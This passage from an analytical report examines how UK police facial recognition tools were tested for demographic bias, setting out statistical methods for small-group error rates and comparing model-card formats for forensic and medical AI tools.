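The last two entries come from a further answer to Parliament in March 2026, in which Jones added that the Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds. The stated reason includes the right considerations, but it would fit any threshold from 0.70 to 0.90. A useful reason includes the trade-off that the person in charge accepted, such as "We chose 0.85 over 0.80 because, in the test, 0.80 found 16 more people per 1,000 mated searches but returned strangers in 25 more per 1,000 non-mated searches, mostly searches for Black and Asian people." A reader may disagree with that choice, but can understand it and work out the downside of the alternative.

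Some police forces that scan crowds with live cameras already publish their thresholds and cite the tests behind them. London's Metropolitan Police uses 0.64 and cites NPL's testing, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Essex and Suffolk use 0.55 with a different algorithm and cite tests by the University of Cambridge. PoliticsHome's *Home Office keep no record police use live facial recognition* reports that Suffolk also describes when an authorising officer might set a lower threshold, such as in a search for suspects immediately after a terrorist attack.

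A card for a retrospective search should include the same kind of rule, specifying who may change the threshold, on what grounds and for how long. It should also list past settings with their dates. If the NPCC had published such a list, anyone could have seen that the threshold went up in September 2024 and came down a month later, and asked what evidence justified the second change.

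## Working out how certain the results are for each group

At a threshold of 0.90, the Police National Database software returned no strangers in 3,914 non-mated searches, an FPIR of 0.0 per cent. Even if the searches were independent, software with a true rate of 0.02 per cent would have had a 46 per cent chance of the same result. The results for each group are even less certain because they are based on fewer searches.

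### Confidence intervals near zero

The most familiar 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of *p*, the rate measured on *n* items. It works well when *p* is well away from 0 and 1. For example, 400 successes in 800 searches give 50 per cent plus or minus 3.5 points. But if there are no errors, the error rate *p* is zero and the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that the tool never makes errors.

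The *Clopper–Pearson* method works for error rates near zero. The 2011 fingerprint study found six false positives in 4,083 comparisons, a rate of 0.15 per cent, and the method gives a range of 0.05 to 0.32 per cent. Six or fewer false positives would turn up only 2.5 per cent of the time if the true rate were at the upper limit, as would six or more if it were at the lower limit. The true rate could therefore be about a third of the measured rate, or about double it.

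### The rule of three

When a test finds no errors, an evaluator can work out the upper limit by hand. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound is one-sided; the upper limit of a two-sided 95 per cent interval would be about 3.7/n.

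To show that an error rate is below 0.1 per cent, an evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error. Each group needs its own 3,000, because error-free results for white men are no evidence about Black women. Six combinations of sex and ethnicity need 18,000 trials in total. A single error in one group raises the number needed for that group to about 4,750. Even a tool with a true error rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted level, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error.

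Essex Police scan crowds with live face-recognition software from the company Corsight. According to a company announcement cited in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, the force has scanned 353,000 faces since April 2026 without a false match. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one false match in about 118,000 faces, which is strong evidence that false matches are rare across the crowd as a whole. If 2 per cent of those faces belonged to people from one ethnic group, the bound for that group would be much weaker, at one in about 2,350.

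### Several photographs of one person

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but the 3,914 searches in the Police National Database test were not independent. The searches used photographs of only 401 people, about ten each. If a volunteer resembles a stranger in the database, several of the volunteer's photographs may produce the same false match.

If all the searches were independent, the upper bound would be 3/3,914, or 0.08 per cent. If ten pictures of a person gave no more information than one, it would be 3/401, or 0.75 per cent. For the 60 Black women in the test, counting people instead of pictures gives a bound of 5 per cent.

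The answer lies between the two extremes, and the published *standard errors* help to estimate it. A standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the true value by chance. NPL calculated an error rate for each volunteer, averaged those rates, and based the standard error on how much they differed between volunteers. This method accounts for repeated pictures of the same person. At a threshold of 0.80, the overall FPIR was 2.7 per cent with a standard error of 0.5 points. With 3,914 independent searches, the standard error would have been about 0.26 points, so the real searches provided roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If the same held at 0.90, the upper bound at that threshold would be about 0.3 per cent.

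For Black women at a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 9.9 per cent with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 15 per cent (9.9 ± 1.96 × 2.6). Even 5 per cent is far above the 0.04 per cent measured for white volunteers, so the small sample makes the size of the bias uncertain but leaves little doubt that it exists.

### The Corsight test

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the software used in Essex on video from Mansfield's earlier study, which covers five days and about ten passes by each volunteer. The software compared them with a watchlist of 180,000 custody images:

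| Threshold | TPIR, per cent | False alerts | People with a false alert | FPIR, all, per cent | FPIR, Black women, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8 | 48 | 27 | 1.20 | 5.02 |
| 50 | 91.7 | 21 | 10 | 0.52 | 2.67 |
| 55 | 89.3 | 7 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 86.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 63 | 83.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups in either TPIR or FPIR at 55, the setting that Essex Police use, but it did find one in FPIR at 50. A difference is usually called *statistically significant* if its *p-value* is below 5 per cent. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large between groups that truly perform alike.

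Black women's FPIR was about five times the overall rate at thresholds of both 50 and 55, but the number of people with false alerts fell from ten to three. The group averages imply that one Black woman, who walked past the cameras ten times, triggered five of the seven false alerts at 55, while an Asian man and a Black man triggered one each. Three people are too few to show a bias or rule one out. The result at 50 is also uncertain, because Black women's rate was only one and a half standard errors above zero. The clearest evidence comes from a threshold of 40, where the rate was 10.2 per cent for Black women and 0.2 per cent for white women.

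Place and date affected TPIR slightly more than demographics did. At 55, TPIR ranged from 84 per cent on Oxford Street on 7 July to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, compared with 86 per cent for white men and 94 per cent for Black men. The difference between deployments was statistically significant (p = 0.001). More Black volunteers came on 28 July than on other days, so good conditions that day may account for part of their higher TPIR. A tester could avoid this by spreading each group evenly over the days.

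The variation between days also makes the overall figure less certain. Its standard error of 0.9 points gives an interval of about 87.5 to 91 per cent, but this accounts only for chance variation among the volunteers. If the five deployments are a sample of all the places and days on which police might use the software, the interval for the average widens to about 84 to 94 per cent, and the figure for a single new deployment could plausibly be as low as 77 per cent.

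A University of Cambridge study of the same software, in which 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford, got an even lower result. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised only 50.7 per cent of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Chance cannot explain a gap of nearly 40 points, so something about the cameras, images, software settings or walkers must have differed. A confidence interval would not reflect that difference, because it covers only the variation that the test sampled. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record the sensible advice that Essex Police should bring the two teams together to find out why their results differed.

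### What NPL counts as "equitable"

In its Idemia and Cognitec reports, NPL considers a system equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, or if the variation is either statistically insignificant or inconsequential for the people affected. The Corsight report words this differently, requiring any statistically significant variation to be inconsequential. As a guide to what is consequential, it cites College of Policing guidance that the FPIR should be below 1 in 1,000 in most operations.

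As in Mansfield's study, NPL scaled the FPIR down to realistic watchlists, dividing it by ten for a list of 18,000 and by a hundred for one of 1,800. At a threshold of 50, Black women's rate became 0.267 per cent for the list of 18,000, which failed, and 0.027 per cent for the list of 1,800, which passed. Anyone quoting a rate therefore has to give the list size with it. Essex Police state on their website that the likelihood of a false alert is below 0.2 per cent, "equating to" fewer than one in 57,000 faces. But 0.2 per cent is one in 500, which fits the list of 180,000, while one in 57,000 fits the list of 1,800.

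The condition about consequences is a good one because it concerns harm. But a difference that is not statistically significant passes automatically, however large. A difference can miss significance because the groups perform alike or because the test had too few people, so a developer could improve the chance of an "equitable" verdict by recruiting fewer volunteers.

The 1 in 1,000 standard allows a better check at threshold 55. One of the 60 Black women had false alerts, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 1 in 60 is 8.9 per cent. This is a cautious ceiling on the FPIR because it counts anyone who had even one false alert in about ten walks. Scaled down to a list of 18,000, the ceiling is 0.89 per cent, nearly nine times the standard. For a list of 1,800, it is 0.089 per cent, just within the standard. The test therefore supports the verdict for the shorter list but is inconclusive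 for the longer one.

### From "not significant" to "equal"

NPL's finding of no significant difference in TPIR at 55 across the six combinations of sex and ethnicity (p = 0.15) also looks weaker when two of the groups are compared directly. Black men's TPIR was 7.8 points higher than white men's, and the published standard errors give a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 13 points for that gap.

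The two results are compatible because NPL used an *analysis of variance*, which tests whether there is any difference among all the groups at once. Four of the six groups were close together, which made the difference between the other two harder to detect. The standard version also assumes that individuals vary equally within every group, but Black men's personal rates varied much less than other people's. Welch's version does not assume this. Applied to the published averages and standard errors, it gives a p-value of about 0.02, which would count as significant.

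That brings the test closer to the Cambridge study, which did find a significant difference, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth quote Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, as saying that an offender passing the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. Neither result proves that the software caused the difference in the London and Cardiff footage, because attendance on 28 July was uneven.

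Essex Police paused their deployments after the Cambridge findings and resumed them after NPL's. In Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force says it is confident that a threshold of 55 is equitable, and adds that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The second claim is too strong, because the Cambridge study provides weak evidence of a disparity. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in that study were Black, although Black people made up about a quarter of the sample, and that the researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. If the six errors were independent and unrelated to race, an imbalance at least that large would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

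### The Idemia test and "without bias"

The same slide from a limited finding to a general one occurred with the search algorithm that is due to replace Cognitec's:

| Source | Description of the result |
|---|---|
| NPL, October 2025 | "Considered equitable" at thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 |
| Home Office summary, December 2025 | Has settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance" |
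| Home Office statement on the tests | Has "no statistically significant bias" |
| Home Office announcement, November 2026 | "Proven to be highly accurate and without bias" |

The statement in the third row appears in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, and the last row comes from the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The announcement does not name the algorithm, but the Home Office had chosen Idemia's for its new national service. The third version no longer gives the range of thresholds, and the fourth no longer mentions statistical significance. The Home Office had planned further testing for early 2026, so its latest claim may rest partly on newer results.

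NPL's own report contains clear differences between groups outside the error-free range. At a threshold of 7,727, the TPIR was 97.4 per cent for Asian volunteers, 95.2 per cent for white volunteers and 92.5 per cent for Black volunteers (90.2 per cent for Black women). At a threshold of 2,010, the FPIR was 9.1 per cent for Black women and 3.2 per cent for white women, although the variation across the six groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

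Police would have no reason to choose either setting for photographs as clear as these. The algorithm also improves on Cognitec's. At 2,010, its FPIR for Black volunteers was about twice that for white volunteers, while at 0.80 Cognitec's was more than a hundred times as high for Black volunteers as for white volunteers. With blurred stills, though, police might lower the threshold into the range where groups differ.

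Within the error-free range, the rule of three gives the same limits as before, 0.75 per cent for the 401 volunteers and 5 per cent for the 60 Black women, if people are the independent units. The scores are more reassuring than those limits. Between thresholds of 1,860 and 2,343, the FPIR fell from 10 to 1 per cent, a tenfold drop in about 480 points. If it kept falling at that pace, it would be around 0.004 per cent at 3,500. In a database 92 times as large, this could rise to as much as 0.4 per cent, or one non-mated search in 250. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that the software would be very good in the national database but would still make some errors. The test cannot show how those errors would be divided among the groups.

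### Testing many groups at once

An evaluator who makes enough comparisons will find differences that are due to chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent. NPL's reports compare sexes, ethnic groups, combinations of the two, and age bands. Making these four comparisons for both TPIR and FPIR at one threshold takes eight tests, which would have a 34 per cent chance of producing at least one false finding if they were independent.

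The *Bonferroni* correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. *Holm's* method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. The evaluator puts the p-values in order, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. For Idemia's TPIR at 7,727, NPL gives these four:

| Comparison | p-value | Limit under Holm's method | Significant? |
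|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity and sex combined | 0.002 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Ethnicity | 0.004 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Sex | 0.008 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Age | 0.092 | 0.05 | No |

The differences by ethnicity and sex are therefore unlikely to be due to making several comparisons. In the Cognitec test, when the method is applied to the six p-values for FPIR at 0.80, the differences by ethnicity, by age, and between Black women and Black men remain significant, but the overall difference between the sexes does not (p = 0.025).

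An evaluator who picks out the largest gap after seeing the results has in effect made every possible comparison. The six groups in the Corsight test form 15 pairs, and the largest gap was between Black and white men. The p-value for that gap is about 0.002 on its own and about 0.04 after multiplying by 15 to correct for the number of comparisons, which is only slightly below the usual 0.05 threshold.

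NPL treated such corrections as beyond the scope of the Corsight report and warned that they make real differences easier to miss. This matters more when the developer hopes to find no difference, because a stricter test for bias makes an "equitable" verdict easier to obtain. Corrections therefore justify caution before announcing a bias, but they are a poor reason to declare that there isn't one.

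### Testing for equality

Anyone who claims that a classifier performs equally well across groups should have to prove it. In an *equivalence test*, the evaluator first states a margin, the largest acceptable gap between groups. The claim succeeds only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, which is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

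Suppose the police had set a margin of 5 percentage points for TPIR before the Corsight test. The published figures at threshold 55 would give:

| Comparison | Gap, points | 90 per cent interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men minus women | 1.9 | −1.1 to 4.9 | Equivalent, barely |
| Black minus white | 3.2 | −0.3 to 6.7 | Unresolved |
| Asian minus white | 3.1 | −0.6 to 6.8 | Unresolved |
| Black men minus white men | 7.8 | 3.6 to 12.0 | Not equivalent; the gap may exceed the margin |

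None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant, but under the equivalence test the data support a claim of near-equality only for the sexes, not for the ethnic groups.

The evaluator has to base the margin on the consequences of a gap and set it in advance, because almost any result counts as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. For false alerts, the College of Policing's 1 in 1,000 could serve as the ceiling for every group's upper limit. If the claim requires every group to pass, the evaluator doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a single failure defeats the claim.

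Equivalence tests need more people. If the volunteers' personal rates vary as much as they did in the Corsight test, an evaluator needs about 220 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of confirming that two equal groups are within 5 points of each other. For six groups that is 1,320 people, over three times as many as NPL had.

### Borrowing strength across small groups

When recruiting more people is impossible, a statistical model can improve the estimate for a small group by using results from the others. The simplest kind pulls each group's rate towards the average:

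adjusted rate = average + w × (group's rate − average), where w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

SE is the group's standard error, and τ measures how much the groups' true rates differ. A group with a large standard error has a small *w* and moves further towards the average. For the six Corsight groups at threshold 55, the published figures suggest a τ of about 2.7 points:

| Group | Measured TPIR, per cent | Standard error | Adjusted TPIR, per cent |
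|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 89.2 | 2.3 | 89.6 |
| Asian men | 92.4 | 2.4 | 91.4 |
| Black women | 87.8 | 2.6 | 88.9 |
| Black men | 94.3 | 1.4 | 93.4 |
| White women | 88.8 | 2.2 | 89.3 |
| White men | 86.5 | 2.1 | 87.8 |

The adjustment shrinks the gap between Black and white men from 7.8 to 5.6 points. The smaller gap is a better estimate of what a repeat of the test would find, because the most extreme results in any sample are usually partly due to chance. With only six groups, the estimate of τ is uncertain, so the adjusted rates are too.

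More elaborate models use the characteristics that groups share, so that results for Black men and for white women both inform the estimate for Black women. *A Structured Regression Approach for Evaluating Model Performance Across Intersectional Subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) tested such a model on two public datasets and on partly synthetic data. The model's estimates were considerably more accurate than rates calculated separately for each group, especially for the smallest groups.

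A statistical model may hide the fault that an intersectional test should find. In the Cognitec results at 0.80, the FPIR was 0.4 per cent for Black men, 0.1 per cent for white women and zero for white men. From those three figures, a model that added the effects of ethnicity and sex would predict about 0.5 per cent for Black women, but NPL measured 9.9 per cent. Herlihy and colleagues therefore also test how well the model fits the data, which can reveal that a combination of characteristics has an effect of its own. This check may still miss such an effect when a group has very few people, so an evaluator should publish the measured rate and the number of people beside every modelled estimate.

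## Writing the card for a forensic or medical tool

After testing, an evaluator has to put the error rates, intervals and threshold into a document that a detective, doctor or judge can use. Three existing formats, one for digital forensics and two for medicine, adapt Mitchell and colleagues' card for these readers, but none has a place for everything the evaluator needs to report.

### The Digital Forensics Model Card

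Digital forensics is the work of recovering and interpreting evidence from computers, phones, networks and online accounts. *Forensics Model Cards Generator, V1* (Di Maio, 2025) proposed a model card for AI tools that do this work, along with a web form that produces it. Paola Di Maio is an independent analyst who chairs a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. In 2026 the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group published a revised version as a draft report. The draft is not a W3C standard, and developers don't have to follow it.

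The draft has three sections. In the first, the developer identifies the tool (name, version, developer and date) and describes it by choosing from seven *controlled vocabularies*, which are fixed lists of permitted terms:

| Field | Number of options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usage context | 3 | Standalone, integrated into a larger tool |
| Forensic domain | 11 | Mobile devices, networks, images, audio and video |
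| Type of reasoning | 5 | Deductive (certain if the premises are true), abductive (the best explanation of the evidence) |
| Type of bias | 9 | Data bias, automation bias, none identified |
| Cause of bias | 10 | Unrepresentative data, inconsistent labels, unknown |
| Type of error | 10 | False positive, wrong time, hallucination, multiple |
| Cause of error | 10 | Unfamiliar data, operator error, unknown |

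A developer who needs another term can add one with the prefix "custom:".

The second section divides the work of a forensic tool into twelve stages. It builds on a 2024 model by Christopher Hargreaves, Alex Nelson and Eoghan Casey, who broke down the internal workings of digital forensic tools to find where errors enter and how they spread. For each stage, the developer must answer whether the AI takes part in it, and should describe how. The errors in the last column are illustrations:

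| Stage | Work | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data source identification | Find relevant devices, accounts and recordings | Overlook a cloud account |
| 2. Data acquisition | Copy the data in a forensically sound way | Copy only part of a phone |
| 3. Data validation | Check that the copy is complete and unaltered | Accept a damaged copy |
| 4. File system processing | Rebuild the folders and files | Misread a disk format and lose a folder |
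| 5. Artifact extraction | Pull out browser history, logs and app data | Fail to read a new version of an app |
| 6. Data recovery | Restore deleted or damaged files | Join pieces of two different files |
| 7. Timestamp analysis | Read and standardise dates and times | Apply the wrong time zone |
| 8. Keyword and pattern search | Look for words, patterns or meanings | Miss a slang term |
| 9. Data correlation | Link items from different sources | Treat two people's accounts as one person's |
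| 10. Classification | Sort files or events into categories | Label a harmless picture as illegal |
| 11. Event reconstruction | Build a timeline | Put two events in the wrong order |
| 12. Reporting | Produce summaries and charts | Leave out a warning |

The third section has ten free-text fields, including limitations, training data, performance metrics and notes on whether a court might admit the output as evidence. The web form saves the whole card both in a version for people to read and in JSON, which other software can process.

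The twelve stages are the best addition to Mitchell and colleagues' format, which treats a model as one step from input to output. Suppose someone in Britain sends a message at half past midnight in July. The phone records it as 23:30 the previous day because it stores Coordinated Universal Time, an hour behind British summer time. If the tool reads that as local time at stage 7, the message moves to the wrong date, and by stage 11 the timeline may show the sender texting before a crime instead of after it. An examiner who knows which stages involve AI knows where to look for such a mistake. The fixed vocabularies also help, because a laboratory that stores its cards in a database could list every tool known to make time errors before relying on a timeline.

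The draft covers only digital evidence, so it has no category for DNA or fingerprints. Face search fits only loosely under "image forensics", and no stage covers comparing a trace with a reference sample, which is the main task of most tools discussed so far.

### A valid card with no error rate

Every field was optional in Di Maio's 2025 version. The 2026 draft requires 25 entries: the four that identify the tool, the seven from fixed lists, a yes or no for each of the twelve stages, a description and an intended use. A developer can supply all 25 without testing the tool. Evaluation data, performance metrics, limitations, training data and out-of-scope uses are still optional. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group says developers "should" complete these fields when they have the information, but a card that omits them still conforms.

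A card for the face-search software in the UK's Police National Database would be valid if someone chose "integrated", "image-forensics" and "inductive", put "data-bias" under bias and "multiple" under errors, gave both causes as "unknown", answered the twelve questions and added two sentences of description. A reader would learn that the tool has some bias and makes some errors, but not that at one setting, when the person had no image in the database searched, it returned false matches in 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women and none for white men.

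The fixed lists also lose information. The error field holds a single value, but any tool with a threshold can produce both false positives and false negatives, so "multiple" is the accurate answer for nearly every classifier. Under bias, a developer who tested six groups thoroughly and found no bias would correctly choose "none-identified", and so would one who never tested. The draft also omits Mitchell and colleagues' factors section, their prompt for the decision threshold and their reporting of results by group. A developer could put all of these under performance metrics, but the form has no prompt for them.

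The draft drops the 2025 form's fields for the case under investigation and the hypothesis being tested, which is no loss because they belong in a case file. But the 2025 form also listed the evaluation approach, confounding factors and degree of confidence among its main elements, and the draft has no equivalent for these outside the free text.

Di Maio argues for leaving so much to the developer because forensic users have different documentation needs, a full card takes time to write, and a fast-changing system may need a new one often. She also accepts that optional fields may lead to incomplete cards, and that few people may adopt the format without a mandate or an incentive. The group could address most of these concerns by making the evaluation fields compulsory and accepting "not tested" as an answer. Developers could enter that answer in seconds, and it would be very useful to a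 defence lawyer.

The other reason for saying less is security. A criminal who knows which file formats a tool cannot read can use those formats to hide files. The draft therefore advises developers to consider restricting access to detailed cards for tools in active investigations, and to consult lawyers about any duty to disclose. It also forbids including personal information from cases in the card.

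The risk of helping people evade a search is a good reason to withhold a list of unreadable file formats, but a weak reason to withhold the rate at which a tool implicates the wrong people, since knowing that rate wouldn't help anyone evade a search. A developer could publish the error rates and keep the technical weaknesses in an annex for courts, regulators and independent testers. Regulators need guaranteed access because officials may not volunteer such results, as the ICO found with the face-search bias.

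Neither the 2025 paper nor the draft reports that any laboratory has used the card. Di Maio planned example cards for common tools within six months and a formal evaluation of the framework after more than a year. The group also lists rules for versioning cards as future work.

### The FDA's example card

Medicine has more experience with such documents. In January 2025 the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, included an example model card in draft guidance on devices that use AI. The agency based the card's design on user research and intended it for readers without technical training. It does not require a card, and warns that the example "should not be considered a template".

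The example covers the device and its version, description, performance, limitations, risks, and development. Several fields would suit forensic tools, including those where the developer states how far the device automates a decision compared with current practice, which patients the data represent poorly, and how a hospital can test the device on its own patients before relying on it. Accuracy figures come with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

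The agency also filled in a card for an imaginary product that screens heart recordings for "Disease X". In a test on 25,000 patients from five health systems, the product had a sensitivity of 84 per cent (82.9 to 85) and a PPV of 55.3 per cent (54.1 to 56.4). The developer had committed to a minimum for the lower end of each interval, 75 per cent for sensitivity and 50 per cent for PPV. The product met both minimums, but they appear only in the longer public summary that contains the card, so someone who read only the card could not tell what would have counted as failure.

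The results by race, age, recording device and hospital also appear outside the card. The card instead includes a caution that only 10 per cent of participants were under 40, though that is still 2,500 people. It has no warning about Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, who made up 0.3 per cent of the test, or 75 people. If a fifth of them had the disease, as in the test overall, their sensitivity figure rests on about 15 patients. A developer who copied this layout would give readers the reassuring overall figures in the card and leave the weakest evidence elsewhere in the document.

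The card also doesn't show the test's base rate of 20 per cent next to the PPV. If 5 per cent of a clinic's patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 21 per cent.

The guidance may change, because it was still a draft when the FDA drew up its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. That plan puts the final version on the agency's B-list, which has lower priority than its A-list.

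### The Coalition for Health AI's card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US group whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The CHAI (2024) template describes a product in a particular clinical use rather than a general-purpose model. It first lists the developer, version, intended patients, users and workflow, including whether a human has to oversee the tool. It then gives warnings and details of the data and maintenance. Many of the fields follow a federal rule on decision-support software. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the disclosures required by that rule to a nutrition label.

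The test results go into three columns: usefulness, fairness and safety. In each, the developer must state the purpose of the measure, the result, its interpretation, the type of test, the data and a justification. Two instructions are particularly good. The developer must name whoever ran any external test, and must explain in the fairness column which groups the test did and did not consider, and why. The second is a version of Mitchell and colleagues' comparison of relevant and evaluation factors. But the template has no prompt for a confidence interval or a threshold.

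CHAI also says the developer should issue a new card if the intended use changes, a new risk emerges, the main results shift significantly, or the model's structure or training changes, for example by adding children's data to the training set. The developer and the hospital agree on how far performance may drift before someone tests the model again. Users should ask for an updated card every year.

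Evidence that model cards are used is easier to find in medicine than in forensics, though much of it comes from the organisations promoting the cards. CHAI runs a public registry, whose page on the format, *Applied Model Card*, names 36 supporting organisations. The page's completed example is for Aidoc's software for suspected bleeding inside the skull. The page still calls the template a draft, two years after the first version. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI creates central repository for AI model cards*, software flags incomplete cards and a person reviews them. CHAI also reports that HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, has built the card into a guide for marking records that AI has influenced.

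AuntMinnie's *RSNA expands ATLAS platform* reports that a separate, larger library of radiology tools, launched by the Radiological Society of North America in November 2025, had collected more than 230 cards for models and datasets. Each card has a permanent identifier that a paper or report can cite. These numbers show that developers will fill in a standard form, but not whether hospitals choose better tools as a result. CHAI's *Case Study* (2026) describes review committees with growing queues of products and too few staff. Cards in one format could save such a committee time even if they had no effect on its decisions.

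### An adapted card

The formats have different gaps:

| Prompt | Mitchell and colleagues | Digital forensics draft | FDA example | CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| Results by group | Yes | No | Outside the card | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Decision threshold | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human role | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who ran the test | No | No | No | Yes |
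| When to replace the card | Each release | Future work | Update plan | Yes |

A forensic or medical card needs all seven, plus the testable claim with its bound. The following version combines them. The last column shows who usually has the information, since a vendor who sells software to a police force may not know which threshold the force uses or who checks the results:

| Field | What to write | Who knows it |
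|---|---|---|
| Claim | The task, the conditions and a bound on each error rate, all fixed before the test | Buyer and developer |
| Version | Release, settings, training data and changes since the last release | Developer |
| Uses and prohibited uses | Who may use the tool, for what decisions, and which inputs they must reject | Organisation using it |
| Factors | Two lists: those tested, and those that matter but were not tested, with reasons | Tester |
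| Test data | Source, date, number of items and people, source of the ground truth, and any items rejected or corrected by hand | Tester |
| Results | Both error rates for each group and condition, with intervals and inconclusive answers, and the base rate in real use | Tester and organisation using it |
| Threshold in use | The value, the reason, who may change it, and past values with dates | Organisation using it |
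| Human role | Who reviews the output, and how accurate the tool and reviewer are together | Organisation using it |
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid, and who controlled publication | Tester |
| Expiry | A date, and the events that would end the card's validity sooner | Whoever signs the card |

For a tool that reports likelihood ratios, the results field would hold the Cllr and the rates of misleading evidence for each condition, and the threshold field would read "none".

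The organisation that uses the tool should sign the card, because it can get the developer's and tester's entries through its contracts, but neither of them can force it to reveal its threshold. Nobody should leave a field empty, because the right response depends on why the information is missing. "Not tested" calls for a new test, "withheld" for a request for disclosure, and "not stated" for a question to whoever wrote the card.

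### The card for the UK face-search software

The entries below come from the National Physical Laboratory's test report, the Home Office's summary of it, and Jones's answer to Parliament in March 2026. The last column marks every blank, meaning an entry that none of these documents supplies:

| Field | Published entry | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | If the person is in the database, the software returns a match in over 99 per cent of searches | **Not stated:** acceptable false positive rate; picture quality the claim covers |
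| Version | Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5 | **Not stated:** training data |
| Uses and prohibited uses | Identify unknown suspects, or missing or dead people, from still images. Police must not act on a match alone | **Not stated:** pictures too poor to search |
| Factors | Sex, age, three ethnic groups, and ethnicity combined with sex | **Not tested:** blurred or low-resolution stills; a database of the real size |
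| Test data | 401 volunteers, photographed in 2022; 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches of about 180,000 images of roughly 116,000 people | **Not tested:** images from police cases |
| Results | See the next table | **Not stated:** intervals for both rates at one threshold; base rate in police searches |
| Threshold in use | A chief constable sets it for all forces | **Withheld:** the value |
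| Human role | A trained user and an investigating officer compare the faces, then seek other evidence | **Not tested:** how many wrong candidates they reject, and how many right ones |
| Tester | National Physical Laboratory, commissioned by the Home Office | None |
| Expiry | None | **Not stated:** any date or event |

The card should include details from the test report that slightly change what the figures mean. The testers marked the position of the eyes by hand in 28 images whose first results looked anomalous, and searched again. Police operators can do the same, but the card should record it. If all 28 were mated searches that would otherwise have failed, the correction raised the TPIR by 0.8 percentage points, enough to affect a claim of "over 99 per cent". The software failed completely on one other image, which NPL rightly counted as a miss. The test also included 24 volunteers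 of mixed or other ethnicity, but NPL gave no separate results for them.

The intervals below are 1.96 standard errors on either side of the published rates:

| Group | People | TPIR at 0.90, per cent | 95 per cent interval | FPIR at 0.80, per cent | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 96.9 | 94.9–98.9 | 3.0 | 1.2–4.8 |
| Asian men | 45 | 99.0 | 98.0–100 | 5.3 | 1.0–9.6 |
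| Black women | 60 | 90.1 | 86.0–94.2 | 9.9 | 4.8–15.0 |
| Black men | 51 | 83.0 | 77.3–88.7 | 0.4 | Too few errors |
| White women | 82 | 92.1 | 89.6–94.6 | 0.1 | Too few errors |
| White men | 86 | 90.5 | 87.6–93.4 | 0.0 | No errors |

The two halves of the table use different thresholds because NPL published standard errors for TPIR only at 0.90 and for FPIR only at 0.80. It chose settings where the groups differed enough to analyse, which is sensible for detecting a bias. But the police run the software at one setting, and NPL did not publish both rates for each group with their uncertainty at any single setting. It could add these figures from data it already has. It could also split the results by type of photograph, which it did only for searches without a threshold. A difference between selfies and custody-style portraits would give a first hint of how the software performs on less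 controlled pictures.

### What the blanks prevent a reader from concluding

The threshold is the most serious omission. Black women's FPIR ranged from zero to 71.6 per cent across the settings in NPL's results, so a reader can tell that the software can be heavily biased but not how biased it is in police use. A defence lawyer whose client came up in a search could not tell the court which row of NPL's results applied.

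Even with the threshold, nobody could work out what share of the lists police receive contain only strangers without knowing how often the person sought is in the database. If the person were there in half of 1,000 searches at 0.80 with NPL's photographs and database, the software would list the right person about 495 times and return only strangers in about 14 of the other 500 searches. If the person were there in one search in ten, the figures would be 99 and 24, so the share of lists with only strangers would rise from under 3 per cent to about 20 per cent. Police could estimate how often the person is in the database by following up a sample of searches.

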